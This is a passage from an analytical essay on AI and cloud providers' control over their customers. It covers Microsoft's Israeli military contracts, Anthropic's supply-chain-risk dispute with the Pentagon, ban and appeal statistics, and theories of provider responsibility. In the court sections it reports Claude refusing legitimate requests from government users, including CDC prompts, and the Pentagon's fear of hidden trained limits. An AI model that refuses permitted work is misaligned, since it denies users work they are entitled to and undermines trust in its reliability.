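- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report concerns anonymously

The item on clearances may be the most important, though Microsoft says little about it. An employee with an Israeli clearance could know what a customer is doing and be legally barred from telling headquarters. Microsoft could receive some warnings through the reporting channel before newspapers do, if employees trust it after seeing colleagues dismissed over protests. None of the five changes would let anyone inspect how a customer uses the service.

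The EFF argues that companies should suspend or restrict services once there is a credible risk of serious harm, rather than wait for a leak, because definitive proof usually arrives after the harm. That threshold seems too low for cutting off a customer entirely, since almost any army at war would meet it. But it is sensible for asking questions, refusing to expand a contract or turning down a request for a higher transfer limit.

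Microsoft already faces another test, which again began with a whistleblower. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that two campaign groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, complained to the Dutch data protection regulator on 7 December about Al Munasseq, an Israeli government app that Palestinians use to apply for permits to work, get medical care or visit family. According to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), the groups say Microsoft's Dutch servers handle some of the app's tracking and security functions, including a requirement that permit holders confirm their return with a selfie and their location. The groups describe the app's most intrusive capabilities as risks and do not claim to have proved that anyone uses them.

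Microsoft answered that it does not monitor customers' workloads, for data protection reasons, but that all customers must follow its terms. It promised to look into the allegations and answer the regulator's questions. EU law lets the regulator demand access to personal data during an investigation, so the regulator could examine data that Microsoft will not, provided the data is still in the Netherlands at the time of the request.

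## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a customer rejects the provider's limits

Microsoft withdrew services from part of the Israeli military after journalists reported how it was using them. Anthropic tried to settle in advance how the US military could use Claude by prohibiting two uses in its terms. The Pentagon rejected the prohibitions and in March 2026 designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note for government contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon made the designation under two laws. One federal court has since ruled against the Pentagon under the first law, and another has ruled in its favour under the second.

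### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

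The Pentagon seemed content with these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

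On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

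At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a caterer that supplied an army base from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

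### What the designation does

The formal designation followed on 3 March and was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It relied on two laws intended to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Section 4713 lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and related subcontracts. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes Section 4713 as rarely used. To use either law, officials must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

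Neither law lets the Pentagon control what a contractor does with Claude in unrelated work, and the government later conceded that Hegseth's wider ban had no basis in statute. Amodei said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, according to an early court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Still, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the government's measures took effect. But Amodei told staff, in a message quoted in the early order, that people saw them as "the heroes" and that their app had reached second place in the App Store.

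Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress allows only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, to hear challenges under section 4713.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
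| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

### Retaliation, according to the court in California

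Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but she found that the government had imposed the added penalties in retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's politics and rhetoric in their posts. In the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation.

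Two days later, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The message is hard to explain if he believed he was dealing with a saboteur. The government also later discussed working with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

Lin then considered Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to use it.

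The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden limits that the tests would miss. Lin replied that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained why it rejected the contract. She held that section 3252 targets covert acts by adversaries, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing stubbornly over terms.

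### A security risk, according to the court in Washington

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on what Anthropic does to Claude before anyone deploys it. The company trains Claude to follow a written constitution and has disabled some tasks entirely, such as making biological weapons. Katsas wrote that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

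The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in the operation. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Even so, a military planner could reasonably worry that a supplier had asked such questions during an operation.

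The Pentagon also had an easier legal test to meet in Washington. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The statute's wording gives him some support, because its list begins with sabotage and maliciously introduced functions, and a restriction the supplier openly announces is neither. If every built-in restriction counts as manipulation, the safety training in any company's model could make it a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what could get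 them excluded.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, before either the same three judges or all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

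Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### An elected government and a private supplier

The Pentagon's most persuasive objection to Anthropic's terms is that Amodei is not accountable to voters, who can remove a president and replace members of Congress. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, an army would have to plan its operations around dozens of sets of conditions, some of which might conflict. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot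 expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

A supplier's conditions matter more once soldiers depend on its product. If Anthropic had refused to sell Claude in 2024, the Pentagon could have built its systems around something else. By 2026 it needed up to six months to replace Claude. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. No commander could sensibly plan an attack that depended on reaching a software company by phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the offer to grant exceptions by phone gave the company such a role, though it may have meant the offer as a concession.

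Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. Amodei wrote in his February statement that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Hegseth had told him that the Pentagon could choose from many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of a lawful operation but could not prevent the operation itself.

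A supplier may also know better than its customer where its product fails. A parachute maker that refuses to approve jumps below a certain height is not setting military policy. This is a good defence of the limit on autonomous weapons, because Amodei objected that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. The Pentagon's own testers may disagree, but Anthropic does not have to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe.

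The same defence is weaker for surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect too much, but he also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. In a democracy, legislators normally update outdated laws, and a company that fills the gap with its contract is making a political choice. That choice still has some justification, because Americans cannot easily object to secret surveillance and Congress may take years to act. Meanwhile, a company can decline to help without waiting for Congress to vote.

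The democratic argument also applies to Hegseth, because Congress decided when he could use the designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon could have taken the less intrusive step of no longer buying from the company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that it had to act quickly. Hegseth's demand that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months is hard to reconcile with that urgency. The government had a better point about subcontractors, since ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from other companies' products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with that too.

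In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. That concern is a good reason to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems while the case continues. But it doesn't justify Trump's order that civilian agencies such as the housing regulator drop Claude too, or punishing a company for arguing in public. Voters can hardly hold a government to account for its use of AI if the companies that know most about the technology are afraid to speak.

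### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop a use that its two prohibitions forbade, so Lin called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". When Microsoft investigated the Israeli military, it could at least examine storage bills and emails.

A limit that exists only in the contract can still have some effect. An officer ordered to run Americans' phone records through Claude could point to the contract, and a lawyer reviewing the order would have to explain why the limit did not apply. The parties also negotiate such terms directly, which removes the doubts about consent that affect the standard terms of a public chatbot. But Anthropic would rarely learn of a breach inside a classified programme, and if it did, it would have to prove the breach without access to the programme's records.

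Limits trained into the model work differently:

| | Written in the contract | Trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| How the customer learns of the limit | Reads the terms | Relies on the provider's description and its own tests |
| What happens during a forbidden use | The model carries on, and the customer is in breach | The model may refuse |
| Main risk to the customer | A dispute, or the loss of future supply | A refusal at a critical moment |
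| Main risk to the provider | It never finds out | The model misjudges the request |

A limit trained into a model can stop a forbidden use that nobody would report. But, as with phishing emails, a harmless request and a forbidden one can look identical. A request to identify a vehicle in a drone image may come from an analyst or from a weapon about to fire on that vehicle. A model could help with an autonomous attack without any sign that it was doing so, or refuse an ordinary request that mentioned a weapon. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show how a safeguard designed for the public can obstruct legitimate work.

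The Pentagon's fear that a tool might fail in battle is therefore a much better objection to trained limits than to contractual ones, because a contract clause cannot make Claude stop halfway through an operation. Yet the Pentagon issued its ultimatum over the clauses, and a new contract would not have removed any trained limits. The government told Lin that it feared secret changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which she took as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

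The D.C. Circuit's reasoning has the same difficulty. The court located the risk largely in Claude's training, but rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The refusal would be evidence of the risk if a company that feels strongly enough to refuse a contract is also more likely to hide its principles in its next model. Law&Crime quotes a filing in which Anthropic says the Pentagon's "true concern" had become limits that the company might "surreptitiously encode" before deployment. Hidden limits are possible, but the Pentagon had found no sign of them. A company planning secret sabotage would also have had good reason to sign the contract and avoid attention.

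OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so OpenAI presumably accepted wording that Anthropic had refused. In an internal memo leaked to The Information, Amodei called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in disparaging a rival's deal. But some employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities.

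If OpenAI's safety layer can block requests, the Pentagon accepted a limit that could interrupt an operation, after rejecting clauses from Anthropic that could not. That might still be reasonable, because a customer can test a known filter and plan around it, whereas a prohibition in a contract could lead to a dispute over its meaning at any time. If the layer cannot block anything important, Amodei's description of it was fair.

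An advance agreement with a large customer would work better if it covered both kinds of limit. The provider could list the forbidden uses, disclose what it has trained the model to refuse, and let the customer test each version before relying on it. The two sides could agree on exceptions before an operation, and the provider could promise several months' notice before withdrawing the service. Anthropic's arrangement already included some of this. The Pentagon tested new models, and a deployed model kept working regardless of what Anthropic thought of its use.

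If the customer refuses every limit, the provider must give in or lose the contract, however the limits are drafted. The September ruling has made losing it more expensive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic could survive the loss of a $200 million agreement, but a smaller company that depended on military contractors for most of its sales would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

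## What published figures on account bans show

Most account bans never reach a court or a newspaper. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day, and very few of them led to a public dispute. The company has published such counts for every half-year since the second half of 2024, along with the number of appeals and the number of bans it reversed:

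| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

The last column shows that Anthropic reversed fewer than four bans in a thousand on appeal. This is not an error rate, because it leaves out mistakes that users didn't appeal or that Anthropic didn't correct. In the first half of 2026, users appealed against about 3.5 per cent of bans. If the rest had been wrong as often as the ones they appealed, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. That is probably much too high, because people who were wrongly banned are more likely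 to appeal than people running fake accounts. The true number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to around a million, which is too wide a range to judge how careful the company is.

The share of successful appeals covers only people who chose to appeal, so it is not an error rate either. Anthropic may also have reversed some correct bans out of leniency. Anthropic warns on its support page that replies to appeals are slower than normal, so it may not have decided all 398,000 appeals by the end of June.

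The bans also cover very different conduct. Anthropic says it bans accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, being opened from an unsupported location, or breaching its terms of service. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also bars firms that are more than half owned by companies based in places such as China, wherever those firms operate. A ban on a student in Beijing who used Claude to translate poetry would therefore count the same as a ban on a criminal who used it to write malware.

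### Why bans rose eightfold in 2026

Anthropic's account bans and appeals both rose about eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic has not explained the increases.

A change in what Anthropic counts may have contributed to the rise in bans. In both February and August 2025, Anthropic named only usage policy violations as grounds for enforcement (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026 it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its regional restrictions (Anthropic, 2026). But the new wording came with the figures for late 2025, when bans only doubled, so it cannot explain the much larger rise that followed.

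Growth is a more plausible explanation. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is also about an eightfold increase, but revenue is a rough guide to the number of accounts because existing customers may have spent more.

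Anthropic may also have closed more accounts that people had opened in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. (Distillation means training one model on another's outputs.) About 500 networks of that size would account for the whole increase, or fewer if each replaced its accounts many times. But people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal when they can open new ones, so banning more of these accounts would probably have lowered the share of bans that led to an appeal, and that share hardly changed.

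Growth and fake accounts also don't explain why the share of successful appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have banned people more hastily, or its reviewers may have become more forgiving. In April, Anthropic started asking some suspicious users for identity documents, but only in "a few use cases", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). It later told investors that it had expanded its detection systems, but it did so in August and September, too late to affect these figures.

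### Nobody counts off-platform conduct

Anthropic does not say how many of its bans are based on what users did outside its service, and no other AI provider seems to publish such a figure. If Anthropic banned the man who sent the false demand letter, his ban would be one of several million, and the public could not tell whether Anthropic had acted on his chat, a complaint from his victim or his location.

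Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes individual cases of fraud, surveillance and influence operations. These show that the company acts on misuse that causes harm outside its platform. But it chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they cannot show how often it acts on such misuse.

OpenAI's transparency page lists government requests and child safety reports but gives no worldwide total for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI publishes more about the EU because the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, requires reports on content moderation. According to the European Commission, these must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. In the written part of its 2024 report, under a heading about accuracy and error, OpenAI described how it trains its reviewers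 and said that a new moderation model had improved by 42 per cent on an internal test, but it gave no rate of mistaken bans.

The EU figures are also easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against a single piece of content. The company sorts its actions by type of violation, how it was detected and what was restricted. These categories can show that OpenAI acted over fraud, but not whether anybody had sent a fraudulent letter. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of its chatbot service that the company considers subject to the law.

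The EU may eventually require more. It imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users there in the six months to September 2026. Anthropic puts its number well below the threshold. PYMNTS reported that in April 2026 the Commission was considering whether to apply these rules to ChatGPT.

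The published figures don't show how many bans depended on evidence from outside the service, but providers could report this without naming anybody. Anthropic already divides its reports of child sexual abuse by how it found the material. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from software that recognises new ones. It could also separate bans that began with its own software from those that began with information from a victim, the police or another company.

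### False alarms among 100 million users

Figures on how a provider first learned of a case would be useful because a detector's flags are more often right when there was already reason for suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning serious harm. Its detector catches 90 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which would be very good for software that has to interpret conversations. It would still flag 99,999 harmless users along with 900 dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

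Human reviewers can remove most of these false alarms. At ten minutes a case, reading all the flagged chats would take about 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people, which a large company could easily afford. But if the reviewers wrongly confirmed just 1 per cent of the false alarms, the provider would ban 1,000 harmless people, more than the number of dangerous users the detector found. Its staff would also have read the private conversations of about 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

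Now suppose that outsiders report 1,000 users to the provider, and that one report in ten is true. The provider runs the same detector on those users alone:

| Users checked (invented numbers) | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 reported users | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 reported users, if the detector wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones | 90 | 45 | 67% |

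The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. Reported users are often in a bitter quarrel, and they may write about it in ways that the software flags. Even so, two in three flags are correct, because one in ten reported users is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 users overall. Reports cannot entirely replace a wider search, since in this example they cover only 100 of the 1,000 dangerous users.

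Reports also help only if somebody reads them. In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT and received one reply in two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reports concerned the chatbot's behaviour, not another user's, and OpenAI may have read some without replying. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company will review reports as quickly as possible and tell people whether it took action, "as appropriate".

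### What a banned user is owed

A user can correct a provider's mistake only if he knows what it was. At a minimum, the provider should tell him about the ban, name the rule and the conduct, and have a person read his reply. Large providers offer some of this but promise little. OpenAI reported that in 2024 it generally let banned users appeal and that a human reviewed each appeal. In May 2026 it said only that it "may" notify users and give reasons, and "may" reassess a decision. Users must log in to reach Anthropic's appeal form. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets it end a user's access if it suspects a violation, a lower standard than the preponderance of evidence that Twitch requires for conduct off its platform.

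Explaining a ban to the user matters more when the ban rests on conduct outside the provider's platform. A user banned over a chat can reread it and guess what went wrong. If he was banned because he shares a name with a convicted fraudster, his chats won't reveal the reason, though he could clear the matter up in minutes if he knew it. The provider may need to hide who reported a user, particularly in a stalking case, but it can usually describe the alleged act without identifying that person.

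EU law requires more than the companies promise. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content must give clear and specific reasons when it closes an account over that content. Online platforms must also handle complaints free of charge and cannot leave decisions on them entirely to software. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to an independent settlement body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

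AI users may find these rights hard to use. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and shows it to the public, which fits a shared chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store much better than a private conversation. The duty to give reasons also applies to bans over information the user provided to the service, so it is weakest for bans over conduct outside the service, which most need explaining. If a provider banned a man for cheating on his taxes, for example, it could argue that it owed him no explanation because he had provided nothing that broke its rules.

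Independent review of account bans has proved difficult for social media users. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a settlement body that covers six social media services, including Facebook and TikTok, but no AI provider. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, of which more than 5,000 were eligible. Platforms usually failed to supply the content in question, so the body had decided fewer than 150 cases after seeing that content. It overturned the suspension in 35 per cent of those. In most other cases it ruled for the user by default, and many users complained that the process had failed them.

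The 35 per cent comes from a small number of cases that users chose to pursue, so it doesn't measure how often suspensions are wrong. Even so, a rate that high is a good reason not to leave every appeal to the company that imposed the ban. An outside reviewer of an AI provider's bans would need to see private chats, so the review should require the user's consent and strict confidentiality.

### Wrongful bans at work

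In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Its technology chief, Pato Molina, said Anthropic had cited policy violations without saying which terms the firm had broken, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that employees lost access to important workflows and data.

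Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the suspension turned out to be a false positive. By then, Molina's complaint had spread widely on X. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company found the mistake itself or responded to bad publicity. Other users said they had been submitting the same appeal form for months without success. Even if only some of them were right, customers should not need a large online following to get a mistake corrected quickly.

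Other companies have made similar mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that it had incorrectly suspended some accounts, and that this had also affected subscriptions and credits. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a post on Google's developer forum, vrbarros reported losing access to a coding tool after a few hours' use and suspected that a browser extension had triggered the suspension. Someone replied that Google was rolling out a "system-wide automated unban".

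In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools disguised as its own to get lower subscription prices. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, an Anthropic engineer said its abuse filters had banned some users by mistake and that the company was reversing those bans.

Automated systems seem to have caused most of these errors, and several affected many people at once. Companies are fairly likely to notice errors of that size because the complaints arrive together. A mistaken ban over outside conduct would more often affect one person, such as a man whose former partner lied about him. No sudden rise in complaints would alert the provider, so it would have to find the mistake by reading his appeal.

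When an account belongs to an organisation, the provider should also restrict as few people as it can. If one of Belo's employees had threatened somebody on social media, suspending his account would have been enough, and his colleagues could have kept working. Anthropic lets individual users log in after a ban to export their data, though it may withhold some of it depending on the violation. This reduces the damage to a freelancer, who can recover old drafts, but it does not help her finish work due that afternoon.

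### Whether bans reduce harm

No published study appears to have tracked whether banned users of AI models stop causing harm, open another account or move to another provider. Some do return, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the reseller network did.

Anthropic has also warned investors that banned customers may come back through replacement accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted them. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken only commercial terms, so this revenue doesn't measure harm. But it gives Anthropic a financial incentive to be slow in finding them, which is another reason to want figures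 that outsiders can check.

A ban can still reduce harm if it delays misuse or makes it more expensive. A provider could test this by comparing users who narrowly avoided a ban with users who narrowly received one, counting how many in each group opened new accounts or appeared in later reports from victims, the police and other companies. The comparison would miss people who switched to a downloadable model and whose victims never complained, so it would probably make bans look somewhat more effective than they are.

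## Where the line could be drawn, tested on the cases

Even if a provider knew exactly how much harm its bans prevented, it would still have to decide which outside conduct deserves one. Lawyers, campaigners, officials and executives have defended five main answers:

- A provider's authority ends at the edge of its platform, and the law deals with misuse elsewhere.
- Authority follows an output wherever serious harm results.
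- Authority extends to outside conduct only where the provider can show a nexus.
- Public authorities decide, and the provider complies.
- The provider and its customer may agree on any limits they like.

### Leave misuse to the law

People who want companies to stay out of their customers' affairs can cite more than a century of American court decisions. In the early 1900s, some prosecutors wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected bookmakers. One court refused to require this, reasoning that a railway could not turn away passengers just because its staff knew they were going to visit a bookmaker. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court declined to hold an email service liable for a defamatory message, on the grounds that nobody wants a phone company to supervise conversations.

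Judges have also worried about how companies would respond to liability. In *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), a tenant injured in a gang shootout at a mobile home park sued the landlord for renting to gang members. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because landlords would otherwise turn away any family whose teenage son looked as if he might belong to a gang. An AI provider that had to pay for its users' frauds would have a similar reason to turn away anyone who looked risky, and it could use software to search their past much more thoroughly than a landlord can. Checks also tend to become compulsory once they are cheap. American courts once thought national background checks too expensive to expect of employers, but an employer that skips one today may struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

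*Protect the Stack*, a joint statement by the American Civil Liberties Union, the EFF and dozens of other groups, also opposes most voluntary policing by the companies that keep websites running. A web host often cannot remove one harmful page without taking down a whole site. And once a company drops one customer, people ask it to drop more. After dropping a neo-Nazi site, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, reported a sharp rise in requests from authoritarian governments to cut off human rights groups. The statement names Amazon's cloud business as an example, so its argument applies almost directly to Microsoft's. It applies less well to a chatbot provider, which can usually restrict one user and explain why.

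The court decisions are a strong argument against making providers liable for everything their users do, but a weaker one against a provider acting on a single well-supported complaint. The man with the false demand letter may live in a country whose police will never look for him. If the provider left him to the law, nobody would act against him.

### Follow the harm

The elderly neighbour has no contract with the provider and no say in how it runs its service, but he bears the loss if it keeps serving the man who cheated him. Human rights groups begin their reasoning with people in his position. In October 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and others published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* applies the UN's principles on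 business and human rights to technology companies, and these principles call for extra checks in conflict zones. On this view, a company's responsibility depends on what it contributed to the harm, wherever the harm took place.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, makes a similar case about individual users. In 29 American states, therapists must warn or protect people whom their patients threaten, and another 17 states permit them to. Lior thinks a duty of this kind could suit AI companies even better, because they owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients. This argument is uncomfortable because it uses weak privacy as a reason to weaken it further. But she has a good example of why somebody should act on warnings. Jonathan Gavalas killed himself, and his father, who is suing Google, alleges that its systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five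 weeks and that the company never restricted it.

Lior would keep the duty narrow, starting with conversations that software has flagged as dangerous. The duty needs some such limit because almost any output can contribute to harm. A wedding speech might start a fight, and a burglar might follow a chatbot's directions to a house.

### Let public authorities decide

The Pentagon and some of its critics agree that company executives should not have the last word. During the dispute with Anthropic, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in the two uses Anthropic prohibited, but would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Breaking Defense, 2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) added that "we don't let Lockheed dictate targeting doctrine".

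EFF (2026) took Anthropic's side but thought it wrong for Americans' privacy to depend on contract talks between a company and the government. It wants Congress and the courts to set the limits. Amodei himself told an interviewer, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

A law has advantages over a company's policy. It binds every provider, so a dangerous user cannot move to a more permissive one, and people can debate it before it takes effect. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a law requiring providers to report serious threats, modeled on the American rules on child abuse material. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, objects that companies now decide for themselves whether to call the police and face no enforceable consequences when they are wrong.

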